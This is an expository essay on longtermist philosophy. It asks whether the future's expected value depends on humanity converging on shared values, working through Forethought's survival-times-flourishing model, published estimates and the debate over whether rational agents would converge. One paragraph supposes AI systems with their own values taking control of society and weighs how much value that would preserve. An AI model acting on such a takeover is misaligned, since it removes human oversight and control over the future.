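# Does the expected value of the long-run future depend on whether humanity converges on shared values?

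## What is being valued, and what counts as convergence

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that people alive today should be especially concerned with how the far future goes. Much longtermist research has focused on how humanity might avoid destroying itself. A separate question is how good the future will be if humanity survives, and whether that depends on people coming to agree about what is good. Survivors might share one idea of the good and put it into practice everywhere they can reach. They might also remain divided, or agree on something that is nearly worthless by the standards of another moral view.

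### Why the far future carries most of the value

The case starts from the number of people who could live in the future. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, suppose only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so lasting to the end would mean 10^17 people. A 0.1% chance of that gives an expected 10^14 (100 trillion) people, more than 10,000 times the number alive now. Even a small chance of settling a fraction of the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars would make the expected number far higher.

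Drawing a moral conclusion from the number of future people requires further premises. Greaves and colleagues add that when an event happens makes no difference to how much it matters, so given a choice between sparing one person from torture in ten years and sparing two people in a hundred years, one should spare the two. According to Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future*, the argument also requires that the value of separate lives adds up, so that trillions of lives outweigh billions, and that the best option under risk is the one with the highest probability-weighted sum of value. Some people reject these premises. On a "person-affecting" view, for example, it matters to make existing people happy but not to create new happy people, and Greaves and colleagues accept that extinction would not be so bad on this view.

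Wilkinson also argues that the expected value of the future may be undefined. If the probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad futures shrink too slowly as the stakes grow, the probability-weighted sum of their values has no definite value, and a theory that relies on it ranks no real-world option above any other. Wilkinson thinks the evidence plausibly supports such a distribution. Most work on convergence implicitly assumes that the sum exists. A limit on how good and how bad a future can be would guarantee this, but many longtermists doubt that there is one.

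The far future must also be something people today can affect. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green, which rolls about until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such hole. The values built into powerful, long-lasting AI systems could be another, which is one reason to ask early what values people will hold when they face the large decisions.

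### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Saying that one future achieves "most" of the value of another requires a unit of value. The usual one comes from *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research group Forethought. Extinction gets the value 0, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. A best feasible future gets the value 1, meaning a future that is exceptionally lucky but not perfect, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go as a very well-informed observer would judge the odds.

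Gambles define the value of futures between extinction and a best feasible future. A future's value is the probability *p* at which having that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For example, a future with a value of 0.5 is as good as a fair coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction.

The method comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and it works only for moral views whose ranking of prospects meets certain conditions. The ranking must cover every pair of prospects and contain no cycles. It must also be continuous, so that small enough changes in probability never reverse a preference, and adding the same third possibility to both sides of a comparison must not reverse it either. Some reasonable views fail these conditions, usually because they treat certain outcomes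 as impossible to compare, and for those views "half as good" has no exact meaning.

A future can score low on this scale even if everyone in it has a wonderful life, because the score measures how much better things could have gone. This makes some scores hard to accept. Someone who gives 0.1 to a peaceful, rich and happy civilisation is committed to thinking that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than the certainty of that civilisation, and Forethought grants that this is not intuitively obvious. The claim is about which prospect is better, not about what anyone may do, so a person can accept it and still think it very wrong to take the gamble on everybody else's behalf.

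Equal distances on the scale represent equal differences in value, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 is as large a gain as going from 0.45 to 0.55. In the literature, a future above 0.5 is called "mostly great" for convenience, but value does not jump at that threshold. Futures worse than extinction score below zero.

Every score also depends on a moral view, here called the evaluating view. A future galaxy could be full of minds that feel unbroken bliss but know nothing, make nothing and have no friends. A hedonist, who thinks that only the quality of experience matters, might score this future close to 1, while someone who thinks that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves might score it close to 0. They also disagree about which future deserves a 1. If most futures scored well on most views, these disagreements would matter little, but Forethought argues that most plausible views are "fussy",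 meaning that few of the likely futures count as mostly great.

### Surviving and flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) splits the expected value of the future into two factors. One is the chance of survival, *S*: the probability that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. The other is value given survival, *F*: the expected fraction of best feasible value that the future realises if there is no such catastrophe. The literature calls them "Surviving" and "Flourishing". The expected value of the future is the probability of survival times the value expected in that case, plus the probability of catastrophe times the value expected in that one. Since the second value is about zero, what remains is

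expected value ≈ *S* × *F*.

A third factor is the chance of lasting through later centuries given survival in this one. Forethought assumes that present action cannot change this chance, so it multiplies the value of every option equally and does not affect their ranking. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes values of 0.8 for *S* and 0.1 for *F* as close to his own views. Their product is 0.08, and *F* has much more room to rise than *S*. The question of convergence mainly concerns *F*.

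Extinction and existential catastrophe are different. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and an ending as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions. People fear a premature ending. An existential catastrophe can also leave survivors. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts as existential any risk that threatens either premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. Permanent disempowerment by AI systems that pursue nothing of value would qualify even if some humans survived.

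Forethought says a catastrophe has occurred if, by 2100, something has essentially guaranteed a future whose value is within 0.001 (0.1 percentage points) of zero. Taken literally, this definition covers some worlds that hardly anyone would ordinarily call catastrophes. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people who stay within the solar system. On a linear view, where achievable value grows in proportion to the resources available, Forethought gives that world an illustrative value of 0.0001. If people locked it in before 2100, it would count as a catastrophe, just as extinction would. The boundary between *S* and *F* therefore depends on the view used to evaluate the future, and an early and permanent agreement on the wrong values could lower *S* and leave *F* unchanged.

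### Four ways values could turn out

The question "Will people converge?" groups together several outcomes that differ greatly in value. Suppose the view used to evaluate these outcomes gives the welfare of digital minds the same weight as human welfare.

| Outcome | What people with power come to value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full convergence | Most hold the evaluating view and act on it | Nearly every government and large owner treats digital welfare as equal to human welfare |
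| Convergence on something else | Most agree, but on a different view | Everyone agrees that digital minds are mere tools |
| Partial convergence | A minority with some power holds the evaluating view and acts on it | One person in a thousand spends heavily on digital welfare |
| Lasting divergence | People stay divided, and almost nobody holds the evaluating view | Many rival creeds, none with much interest in digital minds |

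Full convergence is what Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) calls "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". How widespread it is depends on how much power the people who converge hold, rather than how many of them there are. If a dictator ruled the world, only the dictator's values would count, so anyone confident of full convergence should expect even a dictator to work out what is valuable and pursue it. Forethought reports that a surprising number of readers of early drafts believed this.

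For partial convergence, Forethought sets a rough minimum of one person in a million, again with allowance for power. In a population of eight billion, that would be about 8,000 people of average influence. Partial convergence and lasting divergence can look alike, since both involve widespread moral disagreement. Under partial convergence, however, some people who care about what the evaluating view considers right have resources to spend, and perhaps to bargain with.

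Different people can place the same world in different rows. For example, if everyone came to agree that digital minds are tools, someone who already thought so would call that full convergence.

These claims are also about what would happen under reasonably good conditions, by which Forethought means that nothing prevents a mostly-great future once most people want one. An early, permanent decision could prevent it, and so could competition between groups if no one can restrain it. Predicting that people would converge, given time, is therefore a weaker claim than predicting that they will.

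### Being right, and being moved

If people agree on the wrong values, their agreement is worth little according to the moral view used to evaluate the future. The spread of liberal and democratic values over the past two centuries looks like convergence, but people who grew up with those values are poorly placed to treat the spread as evidence that the values are correct. Forethought remarks that it is trivially true that values have historically moved toward modern ones.

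Correct moral beliefs can also fail to change what people do. Many people come to think they ought to give more to charity but don't. Similarly, a society could settle every question in ethics and keep spending its resources on what it liked before.

Philosophers distinguish between wanting what is good *de re* ("of the thing") and wanting it *de dicto* ("of what is said"). In an example from MacAskill, Bob asks to speak with the manager of a shop. If he asks because the manager is his friend, and would lose interest if he learned that someone else now had the job, he wants to see the manager *de re*, meaning he wants to see a particular person who happens to be the manager. If he has a complaint for whoever is in charge, he wants to see the manager *de dicto*, and if he doesn't know who the manager is, he has a reason to find out.

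A person who wants to do good *de re* cares about something specific that they believe is good, such as reducing poverty or protecting a forest, and would carry on even if persuaded that something else would be far better. A person who wants to do good *de dicto* wants to do whatever is good, so they would switch, and might look for reasons to switch. Reflection, the process of revising one's values through information, argument and experience, can steer what people do only if they have this second motive. Forethought therefore requires it for full convergence, but people don't have to start with it, since they might acquire it as they reflect.

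MacAskill concedes that academic philosophers have criticized the motive of aiming at the good as such, calling it "fetishistic". It can seem cold to help a friend because helping is good rather than for the friend's sake. He replies that if only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, people who never aim at the good as such would reach that range only by coincidence. But if many different futures are nearly as good as the best, ordinary attachments to family, place and cause could be enough to reach one of them.

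### What "accurate" means

So far "accurate" has meant "in line with the evaluating view", which leaves open where that view gets its authority. Moral realism is the position that there are facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks, so everyone could be wrong about them at once. Moral antirealism is the position that there are no such facts. The form of antirealism most relevant here is subjectivism, on which what is good depends on what a person prefers, or would prefer after ideal reflection.

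For a moral realist, accurate convergence means that people come to believe the moral truth. On this view, there is one correct standard for judging the future, the same for everybody, and anyone who asks how good the future will be has to allow that their own present values may be far from that standard.

For a subjectivist, whether convergence is accurate depends on whose values are the standard. On the simplest version, convergence is accurate when others come to share my current preferences. They can hardly share all of them, because many are about me. For example, I want not to starve much more than I want people in general not to starve. A more careful subjectivist measures accuracy against what they would value after reflecting in the way they think best. MacAskill suggests that antirealists interpret every mention of the "correct" view this way. Two subjectivists who would reach different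 values after reflection can therefore disagree about whether the same future contains any accurate convergence, without either being mistaken.

Forethought proposes that readers who find this dispute obscure can instead predict which beings would arrive at the same values under good conditions. Humans, aliens and AI systems might all do so, despite starting from very different places. Humans might converge with one another but not with the others. Or hardly any two beings with different preferences might converge, because their values are idiosyncratic and depend on where each began. Whichever prediction is right, each person would still have to decide whether to endorse the values that the others had reached.

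## How the degree of convergence changes the expected value

Someone who expects full convergence and someone who expects almost none can disagree by a factor of a million about *F*, the expected fraction of the best feasible value that humanity achieves if it survives. The gap depends on how much of the world's resources end up controlled by people who hold the view used to judge the future, and on how much good everyone else does without aiming at it.

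### A model with two groups

A small model, meant only as an illustration, combines these two quantities. On a linear view, one can ask how much value each unit of resources yields. Let people who act on the evaluating view control a share *s* of all resources and put it to the best possible use. Everyone else controls the remaining 1 − *s*, and each unit of theirs yields a fraction *e* of what the best use would have yielded. If a best feasible future is one in which all resources go to the best use, then

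*F* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*e*.

The reasoning behind *s* comes from *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026). Groups with different values might settle different regions of space, in rough proportion to their power at the time. If all but the best uses of resources are nearly worthless, the future could have anywhere from almost none to all of the achievable value, depending on how much territory goes to groups that pursue the best uses. One person can also divide their spending among different values, so *s* is a share of spending rather than of people. If a tenth of people hold the evaluating view, have average wealth and spend half of it accordingly, *s* is 0.05.

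| Share *s* | *F* if *e* = 0 | *F* if *e* = 0.01 | Part of *F* due to everyone else, if *e* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 91% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.010001 | 99.99% |

If *e* is zero, *F* equals *s*. If *e* is 0.01, *F* is at least 0.01 however small *s* is, and the two groups contribute equally when *s* is about 1%. In the bottom row, doubling *s* adds one millionth to *F*, while raising *e* from 0.01 to 0.02 adds one hundredth, 10,000 times as much. So someone who expects very little convergence should think mostly about what people with other values will do with their resources.

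*e* can also be negative, if other people's projects cause more suffering than good by the evaluating view's standards. If *e* is −0.01, the future is worse than extinction unless *s* is above roughly 1%.

The model leaves a lot out. It treats a 10% chance of controlling everything as equal in value to certain control of 10%. That would be wrong on a bounded view, where a tenth of all resources might be enough to get close to the limit. The model also describes the world after any bargaining. A minority that trades well could end up with a larger *s*, or pay other people to raise *e*.

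### How much good do other uses of resources do?

Estimating *e* requires comparing the best use of resources with the uses that future people are likely to choose. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the argument that *e* must be close to zero because almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car either, but that is no reason to doubt that General Motors can build one.

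The paper calls the hypothesis that this gap is still enormous "extremity of the best". Roughly, the other likely uses with positive value would be on average less than a thousandth as good, per unit of resources, as the near-best ones. In the model, that would put *e* below 0.001, and lower still once harmful uses are counted.

The evidence is thin and mostly assumes hedonism. In one survey, people compared the most intense experience of their lives with the second most intense. Over half rated the first at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios. This suggests that a few experiences may be far better than the rest. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too.

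People's attitudes to gambles also count somewhat against the hypothesis. Suppose you could choose between ten guaranteed years as good as the best moments of your life so far and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible. If you prefer the guarantee, you don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best you have had. But humans did not evolve for wellbeing, so they may be unable to imagine how good experience could get. Even if the preference is right, it would support a high *e* only if people filled the future with experiences like their own best moments.

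The paper reaches no conclusion about the hypothesis. This is a serious gap for someone who expects a tiny *s*, because changing *e* from 0.1 to 0.0001 then changes *F* about a thousandfold.

### Three cases and their weights

The likely size of *s* depends on which minds would reach the same values under good conditions. Forethought distinguishes three possibilities: no convergence, convergence among humans only, and broad convergence among a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems.

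Many people hold the humans-only position, but Forethought considers it less likely than the other two. If only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, the preferences humans happen to share are too vague to lead everyone's reflection into that range. Convergence on that range would need a cause outside human nature, such as much stronger arguments for one moral view than for its rivals, and that cause could also influence aliens and AI systems.

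The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt divides the possibilities in nearly the same way and assigns probabilities of 40% to no convergence, 15% to convergence among humans only, and 45% to convergence that extends to at least some alien minds. He gives the middle case the least weight because, unlike the other two, it requires human minds to be special. These figures rest on the assumption that reflection takes people beyond values that merely helped human societies grow.

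Cotton-Barratt also gives about 75% to a wider thesis he calls "convergent morality", that a non-tiny fraction of possible minds, including ours, would end up with approximately the same values after ideal reflection. This could also be true indirectly, if minds that never meet reach a kind of grand bargain, which may be why the figure is higher than 45%. Two years earlier he gave the thesis 60%, and he calls the new figure non-robust.

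Calculating an expected value from the three credences requires a value of *F* for each case. The values below are invented for this example and are not Cotton-Barratt's.

| Case | Credence | Assumed *F* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No convergence | 40% | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Humans only | 15% | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Broad convergence | 45% | 0.3 | 0.135 |
| Total | 100% | | about 0.18 |

With a 0.8 chance of survival, the expected value of the future would be about 0.14. The convergent cases get 0.3 rather than a value near 1 because people might lock in bad decisions before reflecting, or might see what is good but not care enough to pursue it.

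Those two cases account for 99.8% of the total. Raising *F* tenfold in the no-convergence case, to 0.01, raises the total only from 0.180 to 0.184. Cutting *F* tenfold in the other two cases lowers the total to 0.018. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how likely convergence is and how well things go if it happens.

Forethought's own illustrative figures are further apart. It uses an *F* of 0.1 for broad convergence. For no convergence, it imagines a person with a billionth of all power and supposes that the future will be a hundred-millionth as good as it would be if that person had all the power. If we also assign 0.1 to the humans-only case, Cotton-Barratt's credences give a total of 0.06.

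In the humans-only case, if AI systems with values of their own took control, nearly all the value would be lost by human standards, which would lower *S*. Under broad convergence, the same takeover might preserve much of the value. MacAskill notes that AI systems running society could themselves converge on the right view and act on it. A more careful calculation would therefore change *S* as well as *F* between the two cases.

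### The problem of a common scale

Adding up the three contributions assumes that a best feasible future is worth the same amount in every case, but the standard for judging value may differ between cases. If nobody's values converge, the standard is what one particular person would come to care about, whereas if many kinds of mind converge, it is something they would all come to care about, which might be very different.

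MacAskill thinks he would be much more likely to have strong preferences about the use of whole galaxies if there were broad convergence. Without convergence, he thinks his preferences after reflection would probably be closer to common sense. Common-sense preferences are easier to satisfy, so *F* could be high without convergence, even though less is at stake.

Suppose, for example, that *F* is 0.9 in the no-convergence case, but that a best feasible future there matters only a hundredth as much as one under convergence. Averaging *F* across the cases gives 0.54. Measured on the scale of the convergent cases, the no-convergence case contributes only 0.0036, and the total is again about 0.18. Both calculations use the same beliefs about what will happen.

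*Beyond Existential Risk* lists several ways to choose a scale for comparing amounts of value across moral views, and notes that philosophers disagree about which is correct and even about whether such comparisons mean anything. One method treats the difference in value between a worthless outcome and the best possible one as the same on every view, which is roughly what averaging *F* does. Another treats a small, familiar difference, such as whether someone stubs a toe today, as equally large on every view.

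The stubbed-toe method gives great weight to views on which the best futures are extraordinarily good. Suppose one view holds that the best use of resources is ten times as good as ordinary uses, another a thousand times, another a hundred thousand times, and so on, with each figure a hundred times the last. Given how little anyone knows about the subject, it seems unreasonable to be a hundred times less confident in each view than in the one before. But if confidence falls more slowly than that, each new view adds more to the expected value than the previous one did, and the total grows without limit. The paper takes this as a sign that such methods give too much weight to views with extreme upsides.

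### Published estimates

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated *F*, the expected value of the future given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He raised his estimate to close to 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and compromise, then settled on 5–10% after studying them in more depth. Much of his remaining optimism comes from partial convergence combined with trade, so the figure is not a forecast that most people will agree.

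Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker, gave a far lower estimate in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expects a spacefaring civilisation to attain about 0.0001% of all value. He believes that at most a handful of other people share his exact values, and that small differences in values will lead to enormous ones in what people build.

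MacAskill asked how likely John thought it was that people in general would converge on what is right. John's off-the-cuff answer added two routes together:

- People come to share John's exact tastes without being forced to: 10^-8.
- Some form of moral or theistic realism that John does not understand is true (10^-4), the starting conditions allow people to converge on it (0.2), they do so before other values are locked in (0.3), and it motivates them strongly (0.4).

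The second route comes to 2.4 × 10^-6, so the total is about 2.4 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that John is wrong about metaethics, rather than the chance that other people happen to want what he wants. This total is a probability of convergence, not the value of the future, which he puts at one part in a million.

John's answer to a follow-up question implies a much higher figure than his headline estimate. He gave a 1-in-30 chance that people with roughly his kind of hedonistic outlook would agree on the details once they knew the facts, and supposed that 1 in 20 members of the elite would come to hold that outlook. He multiplied the two and concluded that like-minded people would control 1/600 of all resources. In the share model, a 1-in-30 chance of a 1-in-20 share adds about 0.0017 to *F*, about 1,700 times his headline figure. John said he was making the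 numbers up, but he agreed that the exercise made him a bit less pessimistic.

MacAskill argued more generally that such a low estimate is hard to maintain for anyone unsure about their model of the future or their moral view. Giving a 1% probability to a world in which *F* is 0.1 contributes 0.001 to the expected value of *F*. Someone who estimates *F* at one in a million therefore has to be almost certain that every more hopeful account is wrong.

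He also asked whether John would prefer a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of a universe arranged by John over the certainty of one arranged by MacAskill. John, who called himself a "super duper bullet biter", replied that he might have reason to value his own judgment vastly more than MacAskill's, because MacAskill's values give so much less weight to scale.

### Whether the expected value exists

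All these estimates are open to Wilkinson's objection that the expected value may be undefined. The Pasadena game shows how this can happen even if every outcome is finite. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, they gain 2^n/*n* if *n* is odd and lose 2^n/*n* if *n* is even. The chance of needing exactly *n* tosses is 1/2^n, so the expected value would be the sum of 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. But these terms can add up to any total, depending on the order in which one adds them.

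Nobody expects to play this game, but Wilkinson describes a model of the distant future that leads to the same problem. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing in one can affect another. A civilisation spread across many of them could then die out only through many separate disasters. The model assumes that each isolated settlement is at least as likely to found another as to die out, and that the average settlement is equally likely to be good or bad.

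The probability density of a total value *v* then shrinks, for large |*v*|, roughly in proportion to 1/|*v*|^1.5. The expected value is the integral of this density times *v*, and that product shrinks only as fast as 1/√|*v*|, which is too slow for the integral to be finite. The good futures add up to plus infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, so their sum is undefined. Skewing the odds toward good futures does not remove the problem. Doubting the model does not remove it either, because giving the model any probability above zero leaves the overall expected value undefined.

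One reply is that resources are finite. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that mainstream physics seems to allow only a finite number of ways to arrange the matter and energy within reach. The share model assumes this when it divides a fixed stock of resources. Wilkinson answers that nobody knows that growth must stop. For example, some physicists take seriously the possibility of creating new universes, and the problem remains as long as there is some chance of unlimited growth. Setting the value of the best feasible future at 1 doesn't help either, because that future is defined as only the 99.99th percentile, and rarer futures could score far higher.

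Another reply is to give up the rule that the best option has the highest expected value. If each extra unit of value counts for less as outcomes become more extreme, whether good or bad, the sum can converge to a finite value. Wilkinson shows that this works but looks for a way to keep the spirit of the original rule.

His proposal, Invariant Value Theory, orders an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts off the same small probability at each end, and takes the probability-weighted sum of the rest. It then takes the limit of that sum as the cuts shrink to zero. To compare two options, it applies the same procedure to the differences between them at each point in the ordering. The theory counts a higher chance that future lives are good on average as an improvement. It also favors a higher chance of survival, provided that good futures are likelier than equally extreme bad ones.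 On this approach, convergence on good values could make the future better even if *F* had no numerical value.

The theory has drawbacks. It violates the condition that adding the same third possibility to both options must not reverse their ranking, which is one of the conditions needed to define *F* by gambles. In Wilkinson's model, it also implies that even the slightest increase in the chance of a good long-run future outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson accepts that a more complicated model of the future might produce options that even this theory cannot compare.

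## The case that reflection brings people to the same values

Cotton-Barratt gives broad convergence a 45% chance, largely because of how reflection already seems to change people's moral views. People who change their minds after thinking hard about a moral question can often point to an argument that would have persuaded them earlier, which makes the change look more like progress than drift.

The same pattern appears between people. When clever people have thought about a moral subject for a long time, Cotton-Barratt is more inclined to move toward their views than to expect them to move toward his, especially if they already know every consideration he knows. When he imagines giving someone control of the universe, he cares less about their present moral opinions than about whether they would work seriously to find out what is right and then do it. That attitude would be strange if careful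 reflection led people to different values.

He finds these intuitions stronger for ethics than for aesthetics, but less secure than for mathematics, where he better understands how people come to agree. They are also weaker for cultures more distant from his own. His evidence about such cultures comes mostly from past philosophers, whose societies differed from his but also had much in common with it.

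Conformity could explain much of this agreement. People who read the same books and want each other's respect will tend to find the same arguments persuasive, and might agree far less with a society they had never met. Two people can also each change their minds for reasons their earlier selves would have accepted, and still end up disagreeing more than they did at the start.

Cotton-Barratt nevertheless treats agreement among reflective humans as substantial evidence that what people want is not simply arbitrary. Whatever causes the agreement might also affect other minds. He suggests that the cause is a combination of "social logic" and shared evolutionary origins. Any creatures that live in groups have to deal with cheating, trust and the division of goods, and evolution often produces similar solutions to similar problems. For example, octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes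 separately.

Minds could reliably reach the same values even if moral antirealism is true. Cotton-Barratt says that many intuitions that once drew him to realism now draw him to convergence instead.

### Paperclips and staples

One of Cotton-Barratt's thought experiments shows that two societies could agree on a great deal and still disagree about the most important question, which is what to produce. Everyone in one society deeply values paperclips, and everyone in the other deeply values staples. Both societies might forbid stealing and try to put resources where they do the most good, because such rules help a society produce more of whatever it wants. Unlike the love of paperclips, the rule against stealing is derivable, meaning that many different starting points lead to it.

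If human morality works like this, widespread agreement about honesty and cooperation is weak evidence of what people would do with a galaxy. The paperclip society would consider a galaxy full of staples nearly worthless, even if the staple-makers treated one another fairly.

Cotton-Barratt doubts that humans are in this position. Much of human morality seems to have developed because it helped societies increase their populations, feed people and win conflicts with others. If these were still people's underlying goals, reflection should lead back to them. But he thinks reflective people have already moved beyond these goals in many cases and will eventually leave them behind, like scaffolding. This suggests that reflection can change people's ultimate aims as well as their methods.

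People who abandon an inherited aim may not all adopt the same new one. Cotton-Barratt's 40% for no convergence includes the possibility that people's values grow closer at some levels of sophistication and then diverge again as they reflect further.

### Would all fully rational agents want the same things?

Philosophers have debated a stricter claim since Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994), which argued that what is valuable is what all fully rational agents would want. Such an agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options vividly and adjusting one's desires until they form a coherent and unified set, a process philosophers call reaching "reflective equilibrium". The definition doesn't require any particular conclusion, so it leaves open whether such agents would agree.

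Smith's claim covers every possible agent. Smith (2024) explains why in a later paper, *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. Even if everyone alive wanted the world to contain as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would be an accident, because other people could have agreed on something else.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, examines what this agreement would involve. If you and I each want the larger slice of cake for ourselves, our desires match in Smith's sense, even though we are competing for it. Similarly, if all rational agents wanted only their own pleasure, they would have converged without any of them trying to improve the world as a whole. Smith's kind of convergence therefore wouldn't guarantee a good future by itself.

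Smith's theory allows rational people to have different tastes. He treats a preference for wine as part of a person's circumstances, so beer drinkers can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel replies that ideals can't be treated this way, because someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even in situations where they would feel like being cruel. Rational agents would therefore have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes, and also share all their ideals, including personal ones such as always dressing fashionably.

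Smith was optimistic because moral argument tends to produce agreement. He thought this happens because people converge on moral truths that reasoning alone can reveal. Sobel answers that past agreement often came from bad arguments, religious authority, a shared moral vocabulary or the weakness of those who might have objected. Smith would need cases in which sound arguments led radically different cultures to agree.

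*Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends Smith by comparing desires with beliefs. On Smith's account, a claim is true *a priori* (can be established by reasoning alone) if everyone would accept it once their beliefs were fully informed and coherent. The paper argues that we have as much reason to expect coherent desires to converge as to expect coherent *a priori* beliefs to converge. But this comparison depends on Smith's account. People who think arithmetic is true whether or not anyone would come to believe it have a reason to expect agreement about arithmetic that does not apply to desires.

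Reasoning might even push people apart. In *Converging on values*, Hubin (1999) imagines two people who disagree slightly about how steeply income tax should rise with income. After learning all the facts and making their desires coherent, one might want a radically egalitarian society and the other a laissez-faire one. Hubin also thinks it almost certain that some sets of desires can be made equally coherent in more than one way, just as many theories can fit the same observations. If so, two people who start with identical desires could reason faultlessly to different values, and there might be no single answer to what a person would want after reflection.

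Hubin accepts that learning facts can change even basic desires. Someone who loves dangerous sports for their own sake might try to lose that desire after learning how much it frightens their family. But they would try only because they care even more about not frightening their family. Hubin sees no reason to expect that someone who wants others to flourish and someone who wants them to suffer would come to share values in this way.

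These objections are a bigger problem for Smith's theory than for hopes about the human future. Smith's theory requires all conceivable agents to agree, whereas a high *F* requires only that the people who hold power agree on the evaluating view. A lucky fact about human nature could be enough to produce that agreement. Hubin also doubts that actual humans would agree, but his main argument doesn't rule it out.

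Smith now considers his 1994 argument a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each makes their own views coherent and finds satisfying grounds to reject the other's premises. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could justify to one another. Smith could not say which of them reasoned from credible premises without already knowing which values ideal reasoners share, and that was what he was trying to prove.

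Smith's new argument starts from what makes something good at being an agent. An ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and would still do so in many other circumstances. But its later desires could undermine its earlier plans, and other agents could get in its way. Smith argues that ideal agents are most secure against these threats if they all want everyone to be able to pursue their aims and want not to interfere with anyone who does. He concludes that having these two desires is part of being an ideal agent.

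*Rethinking the Moral Problem* describes this as a more limited convergence than the one Smith defended in 1994. He now accepts that other desires are arbitrary, and he welcomes this because it lets people choose how to live. The argument is also vague about how much weight each desire should have. Two ideal agents could agree to help and not to interfere, yet disagree about whether to fill distant galaxies with happy minds. On a fussy view, most of the future's value could depend on that disagreement.

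### Civilisations that approach the best track

Bostrom has suggested that whole civilisations might converge even if they start far from the best future. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) argues that people who care about the far future should consider any lasting change to its course, including changes much smaller than an existential catastrophe. It includes an email in which Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. He also mentioned the thought that many good enough civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning get ever closer to it.

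*Beyond Existential Risk* compares this idea to gravity. A planet captures objects that come close enough, while those farther away escape. In the same way, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might eventually achieve 90%. Suppose half of all surviving civilisations pass the 1% threshold and the rest achieve almost nothing. *F* would then be about 0.45. Helping a civilisation already heading for a near-optimal future would add little, since it would get there anyway.

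A society that can notice and correct its mistakes has some tendency to improve. But it will correct only what it considers a mistake, and Beckstead points out that if values change, future people may not see today's problems as problems. Some arrangements also persist because changing them takes too much effort. People still use the QWERTY keyboard layout partly because so many have learned it. Cultural evolution might even lead most civilisations to the same form even if that form isn't good.

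In his email, Bostrom allows that global values and the ability to coordinate might vary more or less continuously, and that the long-term outcome might vary with them. Beckstead agrees that whether civilisations naturally converge is a key question. He argues that unless we are highly confident that they do, the enormous size of the future is not enough to show that reducing existential risk matters more than other lasting improvements.

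### Experiences that show their own value

Civilisations that start with different values might converge if good experiences reveal their own value. Forethought discusses a view it calls "meta-ethical hedonism", on which goodness is a property of conscious experiences that people can directly perceive. On this view, having a good experience would make a person more likely to believe that it was good. The same could happen to an alien or an AI system capable of the experience, even if it didn't share human preferences.

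Even people who care only about themselves might create much the same world as impartial altruists would, if they all discovered and pursued the same wonderful experiences and if the value of the future is the total welfare in it.

Forethought thinks the view has some merit but warns against confidence in it. The best experiences might be so alien that people could not have them without becoming someone else, just as a bat could not know what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Self-interest would then give people no reason to produce those experiences. Even someone who has found a marvellous experience may not want to create billions of other minds to enjoy it. People's judgments of their experiences may also be unreliable, since an addictive drug might convince its users that it was supremely valuable whether or not it was.

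### Advice from superintelligent AI

Much moral disagreement may be about facts. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people would recognise if someone pointed them out. Superintelligent AI advisers could help remove both kinds of disagreement.

They might also make progress on questions that humans are bad at answering. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that even the most celebrated philosophers are barely able to do philosophy at all, comparing them to dogs walking on their hind legs. Forethought thinks it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. Each person could run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years, with different starting points and methods.

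Correcting factual errors would settle only the disagreements that depend on them. Two people could agree about every effect of legal euthanasia and still disagree about whether respecting a person's choice matters more than preserving life. Better reasoning might settle some of these disputes, but two people who choose different methods of reflection could still reach different answers without either making a mistake.

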